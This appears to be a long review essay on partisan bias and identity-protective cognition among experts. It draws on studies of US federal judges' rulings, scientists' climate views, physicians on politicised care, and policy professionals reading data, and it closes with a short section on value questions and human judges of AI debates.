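This gap includes every way ideology can influence a ruling, including through values intrinsic to the legal question, so it is not the same as identity impact. Because the total gap is small, it leaves little room for partisan bias, unless bias and legal philosophy happened to push judges in opposite directions.

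### Appeals before randomly assigned panels

The largest body of evidence on real rulings comes from the US courts of appeals, also called circuit courts. Each case goes to a panel of three judges, assigned almost at random. Panels with different politics should therefore receive similar cases, so differences in their rulings are probably due to the judges.

Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, used this feature to study about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020. The number is about 640,000 in the journal version, Cohen (2025). Like most researchers, she classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them.

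About 550,000 of the cases had one party that judges might see as weaker, such as a prisoner suing prison officials or an individual suing a company. Cohen counted a win for the weaker party if it appealed and the panel changed the lower court's decision at least in part, or if the stronger party appealed and the panel left the decision alone. In a small group of cases that started in the appeal courts, she counted a win if the panel granted the weaker party's petition. The table shows how often the weaker party won.

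| Type of case | Three Republican appointees | Three Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal appeals | 11% | 16% |
| Prisoners against officials | 14% | 17% |
| Immigrants against the government | 10% | 20% |
| Individuals against institutions | 25% | 33% |
| Private parties against the US government | 18% | 27% |
| All, including cases that started in the appeal courts | 15% | 20% |

After Cohen adjusted for the court, the year, the type of appeal and some characteristics of the judges, the overall figures were 13% and 20%, so the weaker party was about 50% more likely to win before an all-Democratic panel.

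Earlier researchers had concentrated on subjects such as abortion and affirmative action, where political differences between judges are unsurprising. Cohen separated civil cases on such subjects from other civil cases and found almost the same pattern in both. The weaker party's chance of winning was 47% higher with an all-Democratic panel than with an all-Republican one in cases on those subjects, and 44% higher in the others.

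Weaker parties bring most appeals, so overturning lower courts usually helps them. But a greater willingness to overturn cannot fully explain why Democratic appointees rule for weaker parties more often. Cohen found that when the stronger party appealed, in criminal cases and in suits between individuals and institutions, panels with more Democratic appointees were less likely to overturn the decision. In disputes between parties of roughly equal power, she found that such panels were more likely to overturn.

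Two former chief judges of the appeals court in Washington, Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, had argued that politics is irrelevant to most appeals. Cohen disputes this, but her figures are partly consistent with their position. If all-Republican and all-Democratic panels heard the same 100 cases, the weaker party would win about 13 cases before one type of panel and 20 before the other, so at least 7 cases would come out differently, but as many as 93 could come out the same.

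*Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (2026), by Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, covers 32,771 panels from 2017 to 2025. They used a language model to label outcomes as liberal or conservative under fixed rules. For example, a vote for a criminal defendant always counts as liberal. All-Democratic panels reached a conservative result in about 46% of cases, and all-Republican panels in about 68%. Unlike Cohen, they looked only at cases with published opinions, which tend to be the ones that matter as precedents.

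They also compared Trump's appointees with those of earlier Republican presidents. Replacing an earlier Republican president's appointee with one of Trump's made no significant difference to who won. But when sitting with two Democratic appointees, a Trump appointee was about four points more likely to vote conservatively than another Republican appointee. Since the outcomes did not change, the extra conservative votes were mostly dissents.

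### Religious gatherings during the pandemic

Judges were much further apart over COVID-19 restrictions on worship. Rothschild (2022), in *Free Exercise Partisanship*, surveyed federal decisions on whether bans on religious gatherings violated the constitutional right to free exercise of religion. No Democratic appointees sided with the religious plaintiffs, compared with 66% of Republican appointees and 82% of Trump appointees.

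The dispute over health restrictions on worship closely resembled the group conflicts that Kahan studies, because it combined religion with a risk that had already divided the public. But it also raised questions of value, such as how much protection worship deserves when it endangers other people's health, and which shops or workplaces were a fair comparison for a church. Principled disagreements on these questions could have split judges along party lines. Rothschild notes that free exercise rulings followed party lines less closely in earlier periods, which suggests that something besides long-standing legal philosophy was involved, though these cases were also unlike earlier ones.

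### Rulings on the second Trump administration

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his opponents challenged many of his policies in court, and several organisations have counted the results. In July of that year, The Washington Times (2025) published figures for district judges, who hold trials and usually decide alone. The Daily Beast's *New Study Shows Shocking Extent of Trump Appointees' Loyalty* gives figures from Court Accountability, a watchdog group that examined 245 district court orders.

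The New York Times examined every appeal court ruling on the Trump administration's agenda in 2025, more than 500 orders, according to ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor*. *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026), a summary by Axios, gives the breakdown by appointing president. The table shows the share of rulings or votes in the administration's favour.

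| Courts and date | Democratic appointees | Other Republican appointees | Trump appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial courts, to July 2025 | 18–21% | 16% (George W. Bush's only) | 70% |
| Trial courts, to January 2026 | 39% | 21% | 69% |
| Appeal courts, 2025 | 27% | 68% | 92% |

The two trial-court counts differ on Democratic appointees, probably because they include different orders. Court Accountability found that the administration won 41% of the time in the trial courts, while the New York Times found 25%. In both counts in the table, Trump's appointees ruled for the administration about 70% of the time and other Republican appointees about 20% of the time. The main division in the trial courts was therefore between Trump's appointees and all other judges, rather than between the parties.

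The appeal courts also divided along party lines, but a few judges account for much of the 92% figure. Critics quoted in Raw Story's *Experts in awe as Trump racks up 'remarkable' record of court smackdowns* point out that more than half of the rulings for the administration by Trump's appeal judges came from three members of one court, who happened to sit on successive emergency panels. The government also chooses which defeats to appeal, so it can avoid appealing its weakest cases.

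Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, counted judges' votes on the administration's immigration policies up to August 2025. Among trial and appeal judges combined, Trump's appointees voted for the government 58% of the time, other Republican appointees 29% and Democratic appointees 21%. The first two percentages come from only 19 and 21 votes.

Among Trump's appointees, those aged 55 or under voted for the government 80% of the time (8 of 10 votes), and older ones 33% (3 of 9). Klerman suggests that the younger judges may be "auditioning" for promotion, because presidents seldom promote judges older than 55. He reports that the difference is statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

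Klerman also summarises a study of gun-rights cases by Rebecca Brown, Lee Epstein and Mitu Gulati, who found a similar age gap among Republican appointees. Stephen Choi, Gulati and Eric Posner found no such gap among Trump's appointees in religious-freedom cases. A judge who rules with promotion in mind is pursuing her own career, and may know it, so her failure of impartiality would be different from identity-protective cognition.

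### Comparing the size of the effects

Experimenters and people who count rulings disagree partly about which words to use. The next table converts the gaps in real rulings to standard deviations, using the same bell-curve assumption as before, so they can be compared with the result of the 25 experiments.

| Evidence | Rates compared | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 experiments on judges | – | 0 to 0.25 |
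| Appeals with a weaker party, 1985–2020 | 13% and 20% | 0.3 |
| Published appeals, 2017–2025 | 46% and 68% | 0.6 |
| Appeal votes on Trump's policies: Democratic and other Republican appointees | 27% and 68% | 1.1 |
| Appeal votes on Trump's policies: Democratic and Trump appointees | 27% and 92% | 2.0 |

In ordinary appeals, the gap that Cohen calls pervasive is about as large as the one that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe as very little. Cohen's figure compares whole panels of three judges, so the influence of a single judge's politics is presumably smaller. The two kinds of evidence are consistent here, because the effect is small in each case but appears in a great many.

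The experiments and the rulings conflict over the most political disputes, where the gap between judges in their rulings is four to eight times as large as any gap in the experiments' overall results. There are four main possible explanations.

### Hard cases are the ones people litigate

As Kahan and colleagues point out, studies of rulings leave out the easy disputes, which tend to settle. A common economic argument explains why by comparing what each side expects from a trial. Suppose two companies are arguing over $100,000 and each would spend $10,000 on a trial. If both think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to end up with $80,000 and the defendant expects to lose $100,000, so any settlement between those sums suits them both. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff rates its chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant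 does. Disagreements that large are more likely when the law or the facts are unclear.

Rachlinski and Wistrich cite this idea, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed in 1984, as a reason judges must decide many close cases. The idea also fits Cohen's results on appeals. Her figures imply a gap of about 13 points between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels in published cases, which tend to be harder, and about 5 points in unpublished ones.

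But this argument does not explain why real rulings show more ideology than experiments do, because experimenters choose hard cases too. Kahan and colleagues, for example, deliberately wrote ambiguous statutes. The argument also applies poorly to criminal defendants and prisoners, who can seldom settle an appeal. They are the weaker party in more than half of Cohen's cases that have one. The weaker party lost more than 80% of the time, so most of those appeals were probably not close.

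Plaintiffs challenging government policy can often choose where to sue, which creates a different kind of selection. The Federalist's *80 Percent of Anti-Trump Lawsuits Are Filed in Courts* (2025), citing another outlet's count, reports that about 60% of suits against the administration went to three district courts with mostly Democratic appointees. Trump's appointees may therefore have heard a different set of cases from other judges, and the simple counts do not adjust for this.

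The sample of policies is also skewed. Maya Sen, a political scientist at Harvard, said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Finds New Legal Obstacles From His Own Judicial Appointees* that the administration's defeats before its own appointees suggest its policies are unusually extreme. If she is right, low rates of support among other judges may reflect weak legal arguments more than hostility to the president. Bias would then be a less likely explanation for the low figures and a more likely one for the 92% figure.

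### Some legal questions call on values

*What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* (Fischman and Law, 2009) extends the point about Douglas and Bork to cases where the law gives judges discretion. A judge who consistently uses that discretion in a conservative direction is acting ideologically without disobeying the law.

Judges' legal views could account for much of what Cohen found. A judge may favour the weaker party because she reads prisoners' rights broadly, or overturn more decisions because she cares more about correcting errors than about saving the courts' time. Cohen lists these views among the possible causes, along with sympathy for the weak, and takes no position on which party's appointees are right.

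If legal philosophy explains how judges rule, they should apply it the same way when the parties change places. Real court cases occasionally allow something close to this test, and some of the results suggest that judges do not apply it consistently.

Choi, Gulati and Posner's study of appeals on religious freedom is one of these. According to Klerman, Trump's appointees voted for Christian or Jewish claimants 54% of the time and for Muslim claimants 17% of the time. Democratic appointees did so 31% and 44% of the time. If Muslim claimants are treated as the side that Democratic appointees favour, which is crude, the calculation from the 2016 experiment gives:

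((54 − 17) + (44 − 31)) ÷ 2 = (37 + 13) ÷ 2 = 25 points

That is close to the 22 points that Kahan and colleagues estimated for the public. A general difference in the strength of the claims could not explain it, because such a difference would have moved both groups of judges in the same direction. But the cases differed as well as the claimants. If Muslim claimants were more often prisoners, for instance, Democratic appointees might have favoured them for that reason, although Cohen's gap in prisoner cases was only 3 points.

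ABA Journal's *Which judges are most likely to issue nationwide injunctions?* describes a count of court orders that blocked a government policy across the whole country. Democratic appointees issued 59 of the 64 orders against Trump's policies, and Republican appointees issued all 14 orders against President Biden's policies up to 2023. However, the two presidents' policies differed in content, and their opponents chose which courts to sue in. The count also leaves out requests that judges refused.

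Appeal judges also treat trial judges from the other party differently. Panels of Democratic appointees are 6.9 points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one, and Republican panels are 3.6 points less likely to reverse a fellow Republican, according to figures from Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia in India Education Diary's *NYU Study Uncovers Rising Partisanship in Federal Circuit Courts of Appeals*. This could be group loyalty, or the panels may be reacting to the decisions themselves, since Republican and Democratic trial judges probably decide some questions differently.

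Group loyalties can be racial as well as political. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study of racial harassment cases in which both white and African-American judges were more likely to rule for plaintiffs of their own race. The 2016 experiment measured only cultural worldviews, so it could not have detected racial loyalty.

None of these comparisons is as well controlled as a party-swap experiment. Legal philosophy may explain most of the differences in ordinary appeals, but a philosophy that produces opposite results for Christians and Muslims needs further defence.

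### Presidents choose judges for their views

American presidents try to appoint federal judges who share their outlook. Republican and Democratic appointees might therefore disagree because they held different legal views before they became judges, even if neither group favours its own side when deciding cases.

Changes over time support the explanation that presidents choose judges for their views. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler found little difference between Republican and Democratic panels until the middle of the twentieth century, and a widening gap since the 1970s. A general human weakness could hardly have appeared so recently, but presidents could have begun to choose judges more carefully. Polarisation among Americans as a whole might also have strengthened judges' group loyalties over the same decades, which would fit the trend equally well.

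Selection may also explain part of the difference between experiments and rulings. The judges in the 2016 experiment served on state courts, while presidents chose all the judges in Cohen's study. The experiment may have included fewer people with strong and consistent ideological views.

The recent trial-court rulings are harder to explain by selection for legal philosophy. If Republican presidents had all chosen judges for a conservative legal philosophy, their appointees should have ruled alike. But judges appointed by Republicans other than Trump ruled against the administration about as often as Democratic appointees did. Trump may have selected for something else, such as a broader view of presidential power or personal loyalty, but the counts of rulings cannot show which.

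### Hypothetical cases have no consequences

If judges seem impartial in experiments only because they have nothing at stake, real rulings should become more partisan as the stakes rise. Some evidence from state courts supports this. The American Constitution Society's *Partisan Justice* describes research on election disputes, in which a judge's own party may be on either side, and reports that judges become less partisan when they no longer face re-election. The age gap among Trump's appointees would also support this, if it is real.

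Social stakes cannot explain the partisan gap in routine appeals. In Cohen's data, an all-Democratic panel raised the weaker litigant's chance of winning by 47% in unpublished cases and 45% in published ones. Few people read unpublished decisions, so a judge's friends and political party are unlikely to notice how she ruled in them.

High stakes don't always divide judges along party lines, either. The prosecutions that followed the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 drew intense public attention, and the defendants were widely associated with one political side. Klerman cites work by Joseph Kennedy and Rick Su, who found no statistical evidence that Trump's appointees sentenced those defendants differently from other judges. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler cite a 2026 study that found no partisan differences in these prosecutions. The cases came before a limited number of judges in a single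 district court, so the studies could have missed moderate differences. The judges were also choosing sentences under detailed federal guidelines for crimes already proved or admitted, which left much less room for their own views than deciding how far a president's powers extend.

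## Scientists, physicians and policy professionals, 2015 to 2026

Kahan and colleagues concluded from their experiment on judges that professional judgment protects people from identity-protective cognition in their own field. If so, scientists, doctors and officials should also resist it at work, but not on other subjects. Researchers have studied all of these groups since 2015, but few used a party swap. Most either compared experts' answers with their politics or changed what a piece of evidence was about, and both methods are worse than a party swap at ruling out other explanations.

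### Scientists and climate change

Scientists who don't study the climate are a useful test case, because they know how research works but have no training in this subject. For a Purdue University study published in 2015, Stuart Carlton, Linda Prokopy and two colleagues surveyed 698 scientists from more than ten other disciplines in 2014. The scientists worked at the Big Ten, a group of large American universities. About 94% believed that average temperatures had risen since before 1800, and 92% that human activity had contributed significantly.

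The survey also asked about general worldviews, and the scientists who doubted climate change tended to have different cultural and political values from the rest. These values appeared to influence scientists less than they had influenced the public in earlier studies, but Prokopy said she was "quite surprised" by how much they mattered.

The weaker influence does not fit well with the hypothesis of domain-specific immunity, under which a chemist should be about as partisan on the climate as her neighbours. Scientific training may give some protection outside a scientist's own field. Alternatively, the chemist may never have weighed the evidence. About 94% of respondents agreed that climate science is credible, and someone who trusts a neighbouring discipline can adopt its conclusions. Margolis thought that laypeople also do this when they can recognise expert judgment, and scientists may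 just be better at recognising it.

The comparison with the public is also rough. Only about 57 of the 698 respondents did not accept that humans had contributed significantly to climate change, so the link between doubt and values depends on a small group. When 92% of people agree, their values can have little effect on the percentages. The same was true in the 2016 experiment, where nearly all the lawyers convicted the police officer. The doubters also disagreed with their colleagues about basic facts, such as the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate, so some may have started from different information. The survey shows a correlation but cannot show how anyone would treat new evidence.

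For a more direct comparison, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook ran parallel surveys of the American public, scientists who publish on energy technologies, and policy advisers in Congress (*Citizens', Scientists', and Policy Advisors' Beliefs about Global Warming*, 2015). Ideology divided all three groups, though the scientists were less divided than the other two over whether warming is happening. Among the advisers, the ideological gap was wider for those who knew more about politics, energy and science.

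The pattern among advisers resembles the one Kahan found among the public, where political gaps were widest among the best reasoners. But members of Congress presumably choose advisers who share their politics, and advisers who must defend a party's position have reason to learn the facts that support it. Advisers may therefore gain knowledge because they are partisan, as well as use it to defend partisan views.

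None of these people were climate scientists, the group whose impartiality critics of climate research question. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) compared climate scientists with astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, a field with little money or politics at stake. They surveyed 3,367 people in early 2017, including climate policy experts, students and university alumni. In one questionnaire, respondents rated how important various factors are in causing experts to disagree, from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). The astrophysicists answered about their own field, and everyone else answered about climate science.

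| Cause of disagreement among experts | Climate scientists | Astrophysicists | Alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Financial incentives | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Attachment to a theory that is one's life's work | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Difficulty of getting enough of the right data | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The climate scientists rated ideology as a fairly important cause of disagreement about climate change, although they thought there was little such disagreement. They were less willing than the astrophysicists to accept that two equally well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data (3.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), and more inclined to suspect that an expert who rejects the dominant view is poorly informed.

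A critic could read this as a group defending itself, but Beebe and colleagues suggest other reasons. Cosmic-ray physicists have large gaps in their data, so it is sensible for them to tolerate rival interpretations, while climate scientists often encounter ideological pundits who pose as experts. The survey recorded scientists' views of other people's motives, so it cannot distinguish these explanations or measure anyone's bias.

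### Scientists as reviewers

Experimenters have tested scientists more directly by asking them to review a study and randomly varying its conclusion. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe two such experiments. In a classic one by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building, which reported that these activists had either higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it reported that the activists had higher well-being.

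Reviewing manuscripts is part of a psychologist's work, so this result is evidence against the idea that experts are immune to identity-protective cognition in the field they trained in. However, the ratings could reflect prior beliefs about activists rather than loyalty to the left, and Koehler's 1993 studies of scientists have a similar ambiguity.

In a more recent experiment, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. Those who read a version whose conclusion suited left-liberal views rated the research design higher than did those who read another version. The difference might reflect a loyalty that most Norwegian researchers share, or what most of them think the evidence shows. Separating the two explanations would require comparing left-wing and right-wing reviewers, and there may be few right-wing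 ones.

### Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

A researcher who analyses data makes dozens of judgments, and her preferences can influence each one. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave many teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science, reports that 161 researchers in 73 teams took part, and that they had good reason to be accurate and no incentive to find a particular answer. Their estimates still ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and methodological expertise did not bring the estimates closer together.

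Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose from at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, in areas as different as pensions and housing, and immigration might well reduce support for one programme and not another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not been looking for the best test of the hypothesis.

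Breznau and his co-authors concluded in 2022 that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation. In 2026, Breznau and the Harvard economist George Borjas reached a different conclusion from the same experiment.

Before any analysis, the organisers had asked each participant whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify 71 teams, with 158 members, as anti-immigration, moderate or pro-immigration. They compared the teams' 1,253 estimates, where a positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes.

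| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | −0.057 | – | 0.027 |
| Estimates that were negative and significant | 11.9% | – | 2.8% |
| Estimates that were positive and significant | 3.7% | – | 5.9% |

After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience and academic discipline, the gap between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.085, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. A gap of 0.085 means that switching a team from one camp to the other would move its estimate from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd.

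They argue that the 2022 analysis found no effect of ideology because it held the teams' choices of method constant. If ideology affects results by influencing which methods people choose, comparing only teams that chose the same methods will hide its effect.

Five choices seemed to matter most, including whether a team measured immigration as the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year, and whether it used data from every available country. No single choice made much difference, but combinations did. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average result for each combination that teams had used, and found that these averages accounted for 68% of the gap between the two camps. That share may be too high, because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest results, so the averages for those combinations come entirely from those teams.

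Researchers could produce such a gap without doing anything they would recognise as dishonest. Borjas and Breznau suggest that people stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story. Suppose immigration has no effect, and each way of analysing the data has a 5% chance of giving a significant result in the direction that a researcher prefers. If she tries up to ten independent analyses and stops when she gets such a result, her chance of finding one is:

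1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still be well above 5%.

Other researchers in the experiment had also rated each team's methods from a written description, without seeing its results. Moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. The gap may exist because ideology lowers the quality of research, or because reviewers prefer conventional methods. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional method can be closer to the truth.

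### The dispute over the immigration result

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for discipline by comparing teams within the same disciplinary category. Four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis were each the only one in their category, so their 80 estimates had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include these teams, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

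Auspurg and Brüderl raise a second problem, which the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains. The gap between the two camps was only 0.033 before adjustment, and it became large only when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline. Adjustment could legitimately reveal a larger gap if pro-immigration researchers were concentrated in a discipline whose usual methods give low estimates, because their discipline would then mask the effect of their views. But Auspurg and Brüderl point out that such masking is rare, and that Borjas and Breznau did not explain why it should occur here. In the preprint of their comment, they add that the 2026 analysis used a different outcome variable and weighting from the 2022 paper, and that these changes also helped to produce the effect.

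Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A lack of robustness in robustness checking*. They call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say nothing in the comment requires them to correct their conclusions. They also note that they had acknowledged the small sample and called the findings exploratory in their article.

Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of 883 statistical models, using a lenient significance threshold of 10%. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. The counts don't conflict, because each side chose which models to include. The 883 models combine specifications from Borjas and Breznau's own tables, so they share many of the choices that Auspurg and Brüderl dispute.

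The result is weak because it disappears when 4 of the 71 teams are added back, whether or not the treatment of those teams was an error. The raw percentages also suggest that it is weak. If immigration had no effect, about 5% of estimates should be significant in each direction by chance, and three of the four percentages in the table are close to that or below it. The fourth, 11.9%, is well above it but comes from nine teams, so one or two teams that submitted many negative estimates could account for it.

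It isn't obvious which result each camp would want. A reader of the blog post says that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to reduce support for welfare programmes. If one of these libertarians let her hopes bias her analysis, her result would count as evidence against the hypothesis.

The absence of a significant effect is not evidence that researchers are immune, because the experiment had so few anti-immigration teams that it could easily have missed a moderate bias. Some participants may also have hidden restrictive views, since the organisers would see their answers. The experiment therefore leaves open whether politics influenced the researchers in work they had trained for.

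### Physicians and politicised medicine

Doctors, like judges, train for years and apply professional standards to individual cases. In *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues* (2016), Eitan Hersh and Matthew Goldenberg tested whether politics affects doctors' decisions. They linked the records of more than 20,000 American primary care physicians in 29 states to voter registration data, then surveyed a sample of the Democrats and Republicans.

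Each doctor read descriptions of nine patients, rated how serious each problem was, and said how likely they were to take various steps. Three of the cases involved marijuana, abortion or firearm storage. Democratic and Republican doctors differed substantially in their level of concern and recommended treatment on these three cases, but not on the other six. The result held when Hersh and Goldenberg adjusted for the doctors' age, sex and religiosity, where they worked, and whom they treated.

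The six ordinary cases make this more informative than a simple correlation. If Republican doctors were generally less cautious, or had trained at different kinds of medical school, differences should have appeared in those cases too. But the study did not vary the patients' identities, and the doctors may have disagreed about relevant values. How strongly a doctor should press a parent to remove a gun from the house depends on the risk to the children and on how far she thinks a doctor should intervene in a family's choices. As with judges and the death penalty, such differences can follow party lines without anyone misreading the evidence.

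Disagreement about COVID-19 treatments is harder to attribute to differing values, because whether a drug helps patients is a question of fact. Joel Levin and colleagues surveyed critical care physicians and laypeople for *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople in the United States* (2023). Political ideology predicted beliefs about a range of treatments in both groups, even after the researchers adjusted for local politics and other factors. A preference for partisan cable news helped explain the division, but exposure to scientific research did not.

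The survey also included experiments in which participants evaluated scientific evidence about a drug. Some knew it was ivermectin, an antiparasitic that many American conservatives had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19, and others read the evidence without the drug's name. Liberals and conservatives judged the evidence differently when they knew the drug was ivermectin than when they did not.

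This experiment is the most direct evidence that experts are not immune to identity-protective cognition in their own field. Critical care physicians treated the sickest COVID-19 patients, and assessing clinical research is part of their job. The random assignment rules out the explanation that conservative doctors apply different standards to all research.

The ivermectin evidence does not fully separate group loyalty from prior belief, because a doctor can draw on her existing opinion of ivermectin only if she knows which drug the trial tested. But prior belief does not explain why intensive-care doctors with access to the same journals held beliefs about the drug that matched their politics. Levin and colleagues' finding about cable news suggests that some of those beliefs came from outside medicine.

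### Development staff and politicians

The problem of prior belief mostly disappears if participants only have to say what a table of numbers shows. Someone who doubts the numbers should still be able to say which of two percentages is larger.

In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri used the design of Kahan's numeracy experiment to test staff at the World Bank and the British government's Department for International Development. Some staff interpreted data about a skin cream, and others data about whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty. Their errors on the minimum wage data correlated with their ideological views.

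These officials work for organisations that are supposed to base decisions on impartial evidence, and much of their work concerns how policies affect poverty. Most of them would also have learned to compare proportions rather than raw totals, which is necessary to read such a table correctly. In a further experiment, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found signs that discussion among colleagues could reduce some of the biases they had tested.

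Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave a similar task to 954 Danish politicians in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019). The politicians compared user satisfaction with two providers of a public service, such as two schools. The calculation is easy to get wrong at a glance. If 90 of 120 parents are satisfied with one school and 160 of 240 with another, the second has more satisfied parents, but the first has the higher rate, 75% against 67%. Some politicians saw neutral labels, while others learned that one provider was public and the other private.

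When the labels revealed which provider was public, the politicians' prior attitudes to public and private services biased their reading of the numbers. These attitudes had a larger influence when the politicians received more evidence, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the opposite.

Politicians are an unusual kind of expert. Danish politicians compare public and private services as part of their work, but no one trains them to read statistics, and their voters and parties expect them to hold a position. Unlike a judge, who can do her job well by ruling against her own preferences, a politician may damage her career by conceding that private schools perform better.

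### What separates resistance from bias

The table lists these studies alongside the 2016 experiment. "Partly" means the task was close to the group's work but outside its specific training.

| Study | Group and task | Within trained domain? | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | Judges interpreting statutes | Yes | Party swap | No detectable bias |
| Purdue University | Scientists in other fields, on climate change | No | Correlation | Values matter, but less than for the public |
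| Bolsen, Druckman and Cook | Energy scientists, on climate change | Partly | Correlation | Less divided than the public |
| Bolsen, Druckman and Cook | Congressional advisers, on climate change | Partly | Correlation | Divided, especially the well informed |
| Borjas and Breznau | Social researchers analysing data on immigration | Yes | Correlation | Disputed |
| Hersh and Goldenberg | Primary care physicians assessing patients | Yes | Correlation, with neutral cases for comparison | Divided only on politicised cases |
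| Levin and colleagues | Critical care physicians assessing research | Yes | Random naming of the drug | Biased by politics or by beliefs that follow it |
| Banuri, Dercon and Gauri | Development staff reading data | Yes | Random topic | Errors correlated with ideology |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | Politicians reading data | Partly | Random labels | Biased by prior attitudes |

Training in a field clearly does not guarantee resistance to identity-protective cognition within it. Physicians and development staff showed signs of bias in their own work, while scientists without climate training were less divided on climate than the public was.

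A lack of settled methods does not seem to explain all the failures. Development staff and politicians made mistakes when comparing two percentages, even though the rules for doing so are well settled. The explanation does fit the ordinary medical cases, on which doctors of both parties agreed, since an expert with firm rules has less room to favour her own side.

Freedom in analysis is not a much better explanation. It gives bias more opportunities, but it also produces disagreement unrelated to politics. The review of reforms in science describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, although brain imaging has no obvious partisan sides. Bias also does not require this freedom, since the Danish politicians were biased even though they had almost no freedom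 in analysis.

Feedback, which Kahneman and Klein consider essential for reliable intuition, does not fit the pattern either. Trial judges receive little of it, yet the judges in the 2016 experiment resisted identity-protective cognition. Critical care physicians see within days whether a patient recovers, but they learn little from this about whether a particular drug helped, because the patient might have recovered without it.

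The evidence best fits the explanation that experts engage in identity-protective cognition when the subject is politicised. Doctors were divided over patients whose cases involved guns or marijuana but agreed about the others, and they assessed a trial differently when they knew it concerned ivermectin. Development staff had trouble when the subject was the minimum wage. But the judges in the 2016 study also decided cases on politicised subjects, immigration and abortion, and their worldviews had no detectable effect.

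The difference may lie in which part of the problem was political. In the 2016 experiment, the people in the case had political meaning, but the legal question was neutral, since neither party has a position on whether "knowingly" requires knowledge of the law. A judge could therefore set the politics aside by concentrating on the statute. This would not work for a doctor reading about ivermectin, because the most relevant feature of the study is whether the drug worked, and the answer to that question has political meaning.

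If this is right, situation sense protects experts from being swayed by irrelevant details, but not on questions where the answers have come to signal group membership. This would also help explain why judges who agreed about hypothetical statutes divided over pandemic restrictions and presidential power, where the legal conclusion has a partisan meaning. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the studies differ in many other ways, including the profession, the country and the kind of answer participants were asked to give.

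An experiment on doctors alone could test this. Researchers could show doctors a report of a trial of an obscure drug, varying only whether the patients' charity that funded it was associated with the left or the right. They could also show the same doctors a report of an ivermectin trial, with or without the drug's name. If the doctors ignored the charity's politics but reacted to the name "ivermectin", they would have the same kind of resistance as the judges, and the experiment would show where that resistance ends.

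## Value questions and expert judges of AI debates

Kahan and colleagues excluded disputes about values from their 2016 experiment, but many of the questions people most want impartial experts to decide are disputes about values. Some may also reach the human judges of AI debates, whose decisions developers can use to train AI systems.

### What bias means when there is no right answer

Suppose a student group invites a speaker who supports abortion rights. Protests are likely, and guards would cost a third of the university's budget for all student events. Whether the university should pay is a value question, because no fact or agreed rule settles it. Someone has to decide how much open debate matters compared with giving other groups a fair share of the budget.

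Anna would pay because she thinks the threat of protest should never determine who speaks, while Ben would refuse because he thinks every group is entitled to its share. They disagree about what matters, and neither is biased. Judges ruling on the death penalty may similarly disagree about what punishment is for.

Now suppose the speaker opposes abortion, and Anna, who supports abortion rights, refuses to pay because the other groups deserve their share. She has changed her principle because of who benefits, which is bias even though the question has no right answer. Nobody could detect the bias from either decision alone, because both reasons are respectable and she may sincerely believe whichever one she gives.

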